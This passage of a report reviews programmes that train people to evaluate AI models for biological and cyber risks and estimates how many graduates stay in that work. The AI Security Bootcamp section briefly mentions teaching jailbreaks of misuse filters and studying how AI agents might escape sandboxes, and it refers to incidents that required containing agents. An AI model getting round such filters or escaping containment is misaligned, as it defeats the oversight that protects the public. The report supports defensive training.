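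Curtis also organised a series of online talks to teach protein design to policy specialists. One talk introduced free programming notebooks that teach people to use AI in protein design. An evaluator with a machine-learning background could use the notebooks to learn how biological models work, but not which of their outputs would be dangerous.

### The Johns Hopkins leadership fellowship

The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship, run by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is better known than Georgetown's degree or the protein design module but has less to do with evaluation. The Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities* describes it as a part-time, ten-month programme in which graduate students and early-career professionals deepen their expertise, meet others in the field and build leadership skills in biosecurity policy and practice.

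Applicants to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* must have a master's degree or doctorate, be enrolled in a doctoral programme, or have at least three years' experience in a related field such as medicine, biotechnology or national security. They submit a personal statement, an essay of up to 1,000 words on a current biosecurity issue, two references and a short video. According to the fellowship's page, the selectors also aim for a mix of countries, technical backgrounds and experience. The centre planned to announce the 2027 class by the end of December 2026.

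The application does not test programming. The centre does not list AI evaluation among the fellowship's subjects, but a fellow could choose to write about it. The fellowship is probably most useful to people who already work in evaluation and want to get to know the officials who use their results. It could also help a virologist hear about evaluation jobs, but it would not prepare them for the technical part of the work.

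The Council on Strategic Risks, the think tank where O'Neil began his Horizon fellowship, runs a shorter programme for mid-career professionals, a biodefence bootcamp with an online course and two days in person. Like the Johns Hopkins fellowship, it concentrates on policy.

### BlueDot's biosecurity course

BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs courses on AI safety and biosecurity, gives beginners a short introduction to biological evaluations. Its *Unit 2*, on preventing engineered pandemics, has a session on AI with an estimated 1 hour and 10 minutes of required material. Students read about why language models might increase biological risk and whether AI companies' tests measure it. They also read the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of the model.

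This reading is well chosen. A student who compares a company's results with a critique of such tests will see how large the gap between a score and a real threat can be, which is one of the main things a new evaluator has to understand. But an hour of reading gives no practice in writing a question, running a model or measuring a human baseline.

BlueDot's course best suits people who already have technical skills. In *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity*, a chemist with laboratory experience and a background in evaluating AI agents recalls that several experts suggested biosecurity as the natural next field, which led to a recommendation to take the course. Someone with this background mostly needs to learn about the threats, which they can start to do in a few weeks of reading. A newcomer with neither laboratory nor programming experience would need to learn far more.

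### The AI Security Bootcamp

The AI Security Bootcamp is an intensive course that has run at least once for AI specialists and planned another round for security specialists. Its first call offered AI safety researchers and engineers four weeks in London in August 2025, with all expenses paid (AI Security Bootcamp, 2025). Participants were to learn the basics of cryptography and networks, then how to protect AI chips and software and how attackers can tamper with or copy a model.

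The organisers wanted security professionals with at least five years' hands-on experience for the second round, in Singapore from 20 to 26 April 2026. Participants did not need to know machine learning, because they would study the fundamentals beforehand. The course lasted seven days instead of four weeks, which fits the pattern that experienced security specialists need less extra training than AI engineers.

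Two days of the AI Security Bootcamp curriculum for Singapore are particularly relevant to evaluators. One covers jailbreaks and the filters AI companies use to block misuse. On the other, participants learn to design sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain an AI agent, and study how agents might escape. The incidents AISI reported three months later show why evaluators need to know how to contain agents.

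Most of the other days are about protecting AI systems, including data centres and model weights. The organisers list no session on building a test of how well a model can attack a network. An experienced penetration tester would leave with a much better understanding of AI but would still have to learn to design tasks and run fair comparisons.

The organisers planned for 10 to 12 participants in Singapore and did not announce a number for London. They do not seem to have reported how many people completed either round or what they did afterwards. With such a small and experienced group, they could learn most of this by sending each participant one message a year later.

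### The April 2026 hackathon

People who cannot spare a week can try the field in a weekend hackathon. Apart Research, BlueDot and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub ran one on AI and biosecurity from 24 to 26 April 2026, with teams working online or at sites in London, Berlin and San Francisco. The Cambridge Biosecurity Hub also helped set up ERA's biosecurity fellowship. Apart organises AI safety research events and, according to Kamil in *AIxBio Hackathon*, has run more than 55 hackathons with over 7,000 participants.

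BlueDot Impact asked people to register for approval to attend its *AI x Bio Hackathon* but did not require biosecurity experience. The event page suggested that it would suit people in machine learning, security research, software engineering or policy. In London, participants heard a briefing on the threats and formed teams on Saturday morning. They built projects over the weekend and presented them on Sunday afternoon.

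Teams chose one of four tracks:

- screening DNA orders
- early warning of pandemics
- tools for biosecurity work, such as risk assessment
- security of benchtop DNA synthesisers, which let laboratories make DNA without ordering it

All four are about defence. The organisers rejected proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*). Reviewers also checked submissions for dangerous information before publication and could restrict the release of code and data. These precautions are reasonable at an event open to strangers, but they make a hackathon a poor place to learn biological red teaming, and a supervised fellowship is much better for that.

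More than 550 people signed up and teams submitted at least 85 projects, according to CyberBio26's *Program*, the schedule of a workshop on cybersecurity and biology where the organisers presented the results. The organisers had expected more than 100 teams. If the average team had three members, about 255 people finished a project, fewer than half of those who signed up. More than 40 reviewers wrote over 220 reviews, about two and a half per project, so most teams probably got comments from at least two people in the field.

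All three winning projects were about screening DNA orders. One team built a benchmark, which takes some of the same skills as evaluating a model, though theirs tested a safeguard. Another team examined a weakness in screening and a defence against it. Some projects therefore needed careful review even though the tracks were defensive.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues wrote their CyberBio26 paper as a talk proposal before the hackathon took place. They promised lessons on running an open event about dual-use research but could not yet give any. As a precedent, they described a January hackathon on manipulation by AI, which attracted more than 500 participants and 70 projects and led to poster presentations at a workshop. They thought it had worked well because it produced useful research on neglected questions. They also argued that seeing many teams attempt the same problem can show which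 problems are tractable.

The hackathon is probably most useful to future evaluators as a way into longer training. The organisers invited the best teams to continue their work through Apart's fellowship or a fast track to the CBAI fellowship in Massachusetts. A weekend project gives those programmes better evidence of someone's ability than an application form does, particularly for a software engineer with no record in biosecurity. The organisers have not said how many participants were offered or accepted a fellowship place.

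### CyberCorps: a degree in return for government work

CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service gives American students up to three years of tuition and living costs while they take a cybersecurity degree. In return, they must work in cybersecurity for the government, or for certain organisations close to it, for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. They have 18 months after graduation to start the job and five years to complete the service. Those who don't must repay the money, and any unpaid amount becomes a federal student loan.

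The National Science Foundation's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026) counts 5,341 graduates of the Scholarship for Service (SFS) programme by October 2025, many times more people than all the fellowships for evaluators combined have trained. In recent years about 55% of graduates earned master's degrees, 40% bachelor's and only 3.5% doctorates. The National Security Agency has hired 846 SFS graduates, more than any other employer.

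The foundation gives a placement rate of 95.3%, which excludes 410 graduates who were still looking for a job within their 18-month search period. Including them lowers the rate to about 88%. Excluding them is defensible because some had only just graduated, but it means a hiring freeze would take longer to show up in the figure.

Some CyberCorps scholars do work that would prepare them well for cyber evaluation. Their reported job titles include exploitation analyst and cyber range engineer. At least one scholar has taken part in the Computer Network Operations Development Program, the government course in offensive operations that RAND listed as a preferred qualification for its AI security residents. The foundation doesn't say how many people have held each title, and many of the other titles are in ordinary network defence, auditing or IT support.

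### The hiring freeze

CyberCorps has had serious trouble placing its graduates since 2025. At its job fair in January that year, 946 students met 338 agency representatives, compared with 835 students and 426 representatives a year earlier. The Trump administration then cut and froze federal hiring. Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reported that by October, trained students could not get the government jobs they had promised to take. CyberCorps stopped enrolling new scholars that autumn and resumed in January 2026.

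The few scholars allowed to look for work in state or local government had little more success, participants told CyberScoop. In spring 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cancelled its summer internships for scholars because its parent department had run out of funding. In February it had told applicants to expect 100 places, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. Scholars need an internship as well as a job, and for some this was the second disrupted year in a row.

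The government's personnel office planned to give the waiting graduates more time, and one of its officials was confident of placing nearly all of them within a couple of months. But in May the agencies in charge suspended the rule that about 70% of scholars should go into federal jobs, acknowledging that this was not achievable in the near term.

### AI in the CyberCorps curriculum

While the jobs were becoming scarcer, the National Science Foundation redesigned the scholarship around AI. In February 2026 it published its first call to universities under the new name CyberAICorps. The foundation had also worked with the National Security Agency on two programmes of study, one on securing AI systems and one on using AI for cybersecurity.

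In May the agencies applied the change to new students at universities still running the older version. These students now need a plan for learning about AI and cybersecurity together. Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026) quotes an official email warning that current students "will not be employable" on graduation without a significant AI background. According to the email, security staff will manage AI agents that carry out both defensive and offensive tasks.

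Teaching already varies between universities. Florida State University has presented its work on training people to attack AI models, and the foundation has paid for six new courses on subjects such as machine learning for cybersecurity and AI's resistance to manipulation. A graduate of these courses could be a strong candidate for a cyber evaluation team. But a student can meet the new requirement by learning to use AI to detect intrusions, without measuring what a model can do in an attack. The first students under the new rules will mostly graduate in 2028 or later, so they will not ease any shortage of evaluators soon.

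### Whether a service obligation could keep evaluators in post

CyberCorps suggests that a service obligation can keep people for two or three years. Of the 4,959 graduates in its placement calculation, only 170 (3.4%) were repaying their scholarships instead of serving. An evaluator with a two-year obligation would stay as long as someone on AISI's longest advertised secondment, and would test several generations of models.

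Some graduates also stay beyond the minimum. The National Science Foundation reports a survey of 440 people who had finished their service one to eight years earlier. Just over half had stayed in their first position for at least three years, the longest obligation a scholarship normally creates. Moving to a different position in the same agency counted as leaving, so more of them probably stayed in government. But people who had left may have been less likely to reply, and nobody compared the respondents with similar employees who owed no service.

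Evaluators would have more reason to break a service obligation, because jobs outside government can pay them much more. CyberCorps graduates with master's degrees earned an average of about $87,500 between 2020 and 2025, while METR has advertised evaluation jobs starting at $286,000. If an evaluator owed $150,000, the difference in salary before tax would cover the debt in less than a year, or a company could pay it off as a signing bonus. Few new graduates could get such a job, but those who could are the ones a government team would most want to keep.

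The CyberCorps obligation also requires public service in cybersecurity but not a particular kind of work. A graduate could test AI models at the Commerce Department for six months, move to defending another agency's network and still meet the obligation. Outside government, CyberCorps has placed five graduates in federally funded research centres run by RAND, but work at an independent evaluator such as METR or SecureBio would probably not count. To keep more graduates in evaluation, a scholarship would have to require evaluation work and accept a wider range of employers.

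Above all, employers have to be hiring. CSET's *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*, an earlier study by a Georgetown University research centre, asked the academics who run CyberCorps at their universities how to improve it. They wanted the government to deal with long waits for security clearance and other uncertainties in federal hiring. The hiring freeze made these problems much worse and left graduates at risk of having to repay their scholarships because the government would not employ them.

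A service scholarship for evaluators could work if the testing body reserved a post for each scholar and cancelled the debt if it withdrew the post. Without a reserved post, the service obligation would mostly shift the risk of a hiring freeze from the government to the student. The scholarship would suit a penetration tester or virologist who needed a year of training better than a school-leaver starting a four-year degree, because nobody can predict which evaluation skills will matter four years ahead.

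## How many people finish these programmes and stay in evaluation

None of the programmes publishes how many of its graduates test AI models for biological or cyber risks, or how many still do so two years later. A very rough estimate, based on cohort sizes and some guessed percentages, is that the fellowships and short courses may add between almost zero and about 20 long-term evaluators a year in each field. Three or four seems most plausible.

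### What the programmes publish

MATS now says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its earlier figure was 80%, for people who finished before 2025. The newer figure includes 2025 graduates, so the drop does not necessarily mean that older alumni have left the field.

The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted 25 of more than 270 applicants for 2026, according to the center's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025).

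In the table, "missing" means we found no published figure, and "too early" means the first fellows have just finished or are still in the programme.

| Programme | Latest yearly intake | Length | Share in biosecurity or cyber evaluation | Published outcome | What the outcome counts | Time since graduation | Who collected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, all tracks | About 120 in summer 2026; yearly total missing | 10–12 weeks | Missing | 75% | Pre-2026 alumni in AI alignment, transparency and security | Mixed; date of count missing | MATS |
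| MATS biosecurity track | Missing | 10 weeks in autumn 2026 | Missing | Too early | – | – | – |
| ERA biosecurity fellowship | Missing | 8–10 weeks | Missing | "Around half" | First-round fellows in biosecurity jobs | About 7 weeks at most | Cambridge Biosecurity Hub |
| Pivotal biodefence fellowship | At least 20 planned | 9 weeks | Missing | Too early | – | – | – |
| SPAR biosecurity projects | Missing; 11 projects in one round | 3 months, part-time | Missing | Missing | – | – | – |
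| CBAI AIxBio fellowship | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | – | – | – |
| RAND fellowship and residencies | Missing | 6 months to 3 years | Missing | List of employers without numbers | "Alumni", undefined | Missing | RAND |
| Horizon Fellowship | 35 | Up to 2 years | Missing | Over 90% | Alumni who moved into full-time policy or government jobs | Missing | Horizon |
| AISI secondments | Missing | 12–24 months in 2024 | Missing | Missing | – | – | – |
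| Anthropic Fellows Program | Missing; over 200 people in total | 4 months | Missing | Over 35% | Past fellows who joined Anthropic to work on AI safety | Missing | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Missing | About 5 months | Missing | Too early | – | – | – |
| Johns Hopkins leadership fellowship | 25 | 10 months, part-time | Missing | Missing | – | – | – |
| AI Security Bootcamp | 10–12 planned | 7 days in 2026 | Missing | Missing | – | – | – |
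| CyberCorps | Missing; 5,341 graduates in total | Up to 3 years | Missing | 95.3% | Graduates in qualifying jobs, leaving out recent ones still searching | Search period of 18 months | National Science Foundation |

Every outcome in the table comes from an organisation that runs or funds the programme. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ERA, SPAR, Horizon and Anthropic's. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort started. BlueDot, for example, says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted.

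MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. MATS (2026) warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. It also reports the share of respondents at AI safety organisations inconsistently, as 50–80% or more in the summary but 83–100% for each cohort in the table.

The only estimate that covers many programmes is from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* by Clay, an outsider, who collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety. Clay did this quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and people who have left the field may be less likely to list a safety fellowship. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) thinks the true figure could well be lower, particularly for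 short or remote programmes. The estimate also counts alumni who work anywhere in AI safety, and most AI safety jobs do not involve biological or cyber evaluation.

### People who complete several programmes

Adding the intakes together would overstate the number of people, because some complete more than one programme. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists Severin Field as a technical governance fellow. Field later completed MATS and is now a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. If all three programmes counted Field as an alumnus working in AI safety, the total would include the same person three times.

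Christian Chung went from an IAPS fellowship to RAND as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow. *Christian Chung*, a profile from CNAS, another Washington think tank, also lists him as a 2025 CNAS fellow. IAPS could therefore count RAND as his placement, while RAND and CNAS could each count him as a fellow. He researches international security and technology competition, so he would not add to the number of evaluators.

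Coleman Breen worked on AI and biology policy as a fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, then joined SecureBio and became its head of AI policy. According to MATS, where Breen is now a mentor, the job covers technical evaluations of coding agents, the EU's AI Act and contact with policymakers. Johns Hopkins could accurately count Breen as a former fellow working for a third-party evaluator, but Breen may spend only part of the week on evaluation. It is also unclear whether Breen held the centre's leadership fellowship or another one there.

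Some people learn to evaluate models and then move to other AI work. Maximus Rafla, another of the 2026 IAPS fellows, built a system at CBAI to measure how well AI models can carry out social engineering attacks, which trick people into giving an attacker access. Rafla's current research interests are the governance of computing power and verifying what AI hardware is doing. Rafla would count towards field retention, but not towards evaluation retention unless the testing work continued.

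In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. If each of the 139 had done exactly one other, the 647 people would have filled 786 places in total, or about 82 people for every 100 places. The overlap varies by programme, with 20% of ERA's fellows doing another fellowship afterwards, compared with 7% of MATS's. People may leave less prestigious fellowships off their profiles, so the true overlap could be higher.

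### A yearly estimate

The estimate of how many people stay in evaluation starts with a guess at how many complete biosecurity or security training each year. That number is multiplied by the share who learn evaluation, the share of those who take an evaluation job, and the share of those still in such a job two years later. A final deduction corrects for people who appear in more than one programme.

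| Field and programme | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity: MATS track | 10 | 30 | Assumed ten per cohort, in one or three cohorts |
| Biosecurity: ERA | 7 | 32 | Assumed 7–16 per round, in one or two rounds |
| Biosecurity: Pivotal | 20 | 20 | Planned minimum |
| Biosecurity: SPAR | 11 | 44 | 11 projects; assumed one person each in one round, or two each in two rounds |
| Biosecurity: CBAI | 5 | 15 | Assumed |
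| Biosecurity: RAND | 2 | 9 | Assumed |
| **Biosecurity total** | **55** | **150** | |
| Cyber: MATS security projects | 10 | 40 | Assumed |
| Cyber: Anthropic security stream | 10 | 40 | Assumed |
| Cyber: SPAR security projects | 21 | 84 | 21 projects; same assumptions as for biosecurity |
| Cyber: AI Security Bootcamp | 10 | 24 | Assumed one round of 10 or two of 12 |
| Cyber: RAND security residents | 1 | 5 | Assumed |
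| Cyber: OpenAI | 0 | 5 | Assumed |
| **Cyber total** | **52** | **198** | |

Some of these guesses have a little support. MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026 (MATS, 2026), though its biosecurity track may vary in size. SPAR accepted about 300 people in one round, according to a comment on *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. With some 130 projects, that would be about two people per project. If Anthropic's 200 fellows were spread evenly over five streams and about 21 months, there would be 23 security fellows a year.

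The totals exclude Horizon, the Johns Hopkins fellowship and university courses because they mostly teach policy or general knowledge. They also exclude AISI's secondments because there is no basis even for a guess. Every input in the next table is an assumption, except the few published project and cohort numbers behind the first row.

| Step | Biosecurity, low | Biosecurity, high | Cyber, low | Cyber, high |
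|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates a year | 55 | 150 | 52 | 198 |
| Share who learn evaluation | 10% | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of those who take an evaluation job | 15% | 60% | 15% | 60% |
| Share of those still in one after two years | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Deduction for people in more than one programme | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Lasting evaluators from each year's graduates | 0.3 | 21 | 0.2 | 23 |

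In the high biosecurity case, 45 of the 150 graduates learn evaluation and 27 take evaluation jobs. About 22 still work in evaluation two years later, or 21 after removing people counted more than once. In the low biosecurity case, five or six people learn evaluation and fewer than one takes an evaluation job, so the programmes produce one lasting evaluator every three years. In the low cyber case, they produce one every six years.

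The inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. Suppose 100 people complete biosecurity training each year, 20% of them learn evaluation, 35% of those take an evaluation job and 65% of those stay. After subtracting 12% for duplicates, that gives about four evaluators a year who stay in the field. For cyber, 120 graduates a year, 12% of whom learn evaluation, would give about three if the other inputs were the same.

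The low biosecurity case looks too pessimistic. Two CBAI fellows had joined Active Site by June 2026, and if both do evaluation work and stay, they alone would exceed that case. The high case would supply as many people each year as AISI's whole chemical and biological team had when AISI last gave a figure. This could happen in a year when several employers were expanding, but probably not every year.

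In biosecurity, the share of trained people who take an evaluation job affects the estimate most. Raising that share from 15% to 60% quadruples the estimate, while raising two-year retention from its low to its high value increases it by only 60%. In cyber, the share who learn evaluation has an even larger, fivefold effect, because many security projects teach defence. These comparisons depend on how wide the assumed ranges are, and the ranges are wide because no programme has published either share.

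The CyberCorps scholarship could change the cyber estimate considerably. Assuming that 300 people graduate each year and 1% of them become long-term evaluators of AI models, it would produce three such evaluators a year, which equals the middle estimate for all the cyber fellowships combined.

These numbers are small compared with the 2,000 to 2,500 people Żurek expects to graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. She also found very few programmes that train people for AI security, although nearly half of the AI company jobs on one well-known job board required information security skills.

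### Whether the programmes made the difference

A graduate who becomes an evaluator might have done so without the programme. Selective programmes are especially hard to judge because they choose people who already have the skills and motivation to enter the field. MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or about one in 18. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey would have taken part without a stipend, so they may well have been determined enough to enter the field another way.

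The share of fellows who stay in evaluation can overstate a programme's effect, because some would have done this work anyway. If 20 of 100 fellows are testing AI models two years later, but so are 15 of 100 equally able people who did not get a place, the programme has added five evaluators per 100 fellows. Some fellows also have relevant jobs before they start. For example, Ben Carroll, a 2026 IAPS fellow, already works on national security policy at AISI.

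A placement's effect on the field also depends on whom the employer would otherwise have hired. If AISI hires a MATS graduate but would otherwise have hired someone just as good, the field has not gained an evaluator. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published anything on this question. Żurek's review suggests that junior researchers are now fairly plentiful while experienced ones are scarce. A programme that turns a senior virologist into an evaluator is therefore more likely to fill a post that would have stayed empty than a programme that trains another junior machine-learning researcher.

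Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety quickly, not to recruit only people who would never have entered it. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Speed is useful in evaluation because someone who starts six months earlier may test several more models. But a survey that records only where people work after two years would not show this benefit, because early and late starters would look the same.

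A programme can also help employers by identifying good candidates, even if those candidates would have found jobs anyway. SecureBio or AISI could spend less time on recruitment if a mentor they trust had already worked with an applicant for three months. But this doesn't increase the number of evaluators unless the employer uses the time saved to hire more people or train them better.

### Rejected applicants and independent evaluations

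Rejected applicants are the obvious comparison group, but none of the 17 audited programmes had published a follow-up of them. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one, about 18 months after the decision. The two groups should be similar, because selectors can't rank people very accurately near the cut-off. In one small exercise, a senior researcher compared early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. One of the two who turned out strongest had first been rated "below average".

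Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) applied this method to early-career research grants, where reviewers' scores decide who gets funding. MATS appears to have the records needed to use it too. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* tracks applicants through the selection process. In the final stage of the summer 2026 round, each stream ranked its applicants and put some on a waiting list, and these people would make a good comparison group for the fellows that stream accepted.

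A near-miss comparison measures a programme's effect on people close to the cut-off and may reveal little about its effect on the strongest fellows. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, objected that the programme exists mostly for its top three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both may be right, so the comparison would be more useful for deciding whether to expand a programme than whether to close it.

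The other difficulty is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of people working in evaluation, a study would need about 200 people in each group. None of the biosecurity programmes is nearly that large, so they would have to pool their data or wait several years. A pooled study could measure the average effect but probably couldn't show whether Cambridge or MATS had done better.

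Some commenters wanted a stronger test, in which MATS would choose fellows at random from its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that every cohort matters because powerful AI may arrive soon. Choosing at random only among applicants whom a mentor rated equally would address much of this objection, but might leave too few people to study.

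Kidd said that the funder Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they used a comparison group. Founders Pledge published its assessment of Horizon, but too early to judge the programme's effect on careers.

AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that people who seemed to progress quickly might not have needed the camp, since it attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. ML4Good responded to Thomas-Walters's audit by releasing an impact assessment of its own programme. The assessment included a response rate, an adjustment for people who did not reply and the full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group, but ML4Good plans to add one for its next cohort.

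Long follow-ups are just as scarce. MATS's surveys include people who finished more than two years earlier, but MATS has not published how many remained in evaluation after a fixed period. The CyberCorps survey recorded how long people kept their first position, but not whether they tested AI models. Clay's dataset could help show how many fellows are still in AI safety after one, two and three years, but Clay has so far left that analysis to others.

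### A follow-up that would measure evaluation retention

Thomas-Walters suggests using LinkedIn and conference papers to find out where people work, so that the study doesn't depend on survey responses. This works reasonably well for tracking who stays in the field, but not who stays in evaluation. Breen's title is Head of AI Policy, so a researcher reading job titles would probably miss the evaluation work. A RAND security resident might look like an evaluator but spend the whole year on threat models. Government and company evaluators also do confidential work that never appears in a paper.

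A better follow-up would combine public records with a five-minute survey of everyone who started a programme, including people who dropped out, and of applicants who narrowly missed a place. It would go out 6, 12 and 24 months after the programme ended, with the same dates for both groups. The main questions could be:

- In the past three months, what share of your working time did you spend designing, running or analysing dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models?
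- Did this work concern biology, cyber or both?
- When did you start doing it, and had you done any before you applied to the programme?
- If you have stopped, when did you stop and why?
- Which other fellowships or courses have you completed?

People could answer these questions without disclosing which models they tested or what they found, so most evaluators in government and at AI companies should be able to respond. The start date would capture any acceleration, and the question about earlier work would identify people who were already evaluators. Asking what share of their time people spend on evaluation would avoid an argument over whether someone like Breen counts. The researchers could classify anyone who spends at least half their time on evaluation as an evaluator, and separately add up the fractions to get full-time equivalents.

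Anyone who surveys past applicants should publish their definitions and planned analysis before seeing any answers. Someone who doesn't know which applicants won places should decide whether unclear jobs count as evaluation. The results should give the number of people as well as percentages, separately for biology and cyber, and show how the figures would change if everyone who didn't reply had left evaluation. A skipped question should count as missing, not as "no".

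The study would need one identifier for each person across all the programmes to avoid counting anyone twice. Kairos, an organisation that supports newcomers to AI safety, is building Talent Commons, a database of applicants and participants who consent to be included. The study could use it if enough programmes joined. Programmes would also need permission, or another sound legal basis, to use old application scores for research. They could ask for permission on future application forms. For cohorts as small as ERA's, the researchers would have to publish only pooled results to avoid identifying people.

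The researchers could also ask each evaluator's hiring manager who else was in the final round and what the manager would have done if this candidate had not applied. Thomas-Walters thinks this could take little more than one question. The answers would be partly guesswork but would help to separate posts that would have stayed empty from posts that another good candidate would have filled.

One reader of the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 to reply. Paying that to 300 graduates and 300 narrowly rejected applicants would cost $30,000 for each round of the survey, plus staff time. Anthropic's stipend and computing budget for one American security fellow total about four times that amount. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for tracking outcomes, and it could make a shared survey a condition of its grants. Because it funds several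 of the programmes, an outside team should collect and analyse the answers. The two-year results would arrive in March 2028 for ERA's first biosecurity fellows and in December 2028 for MATS's.
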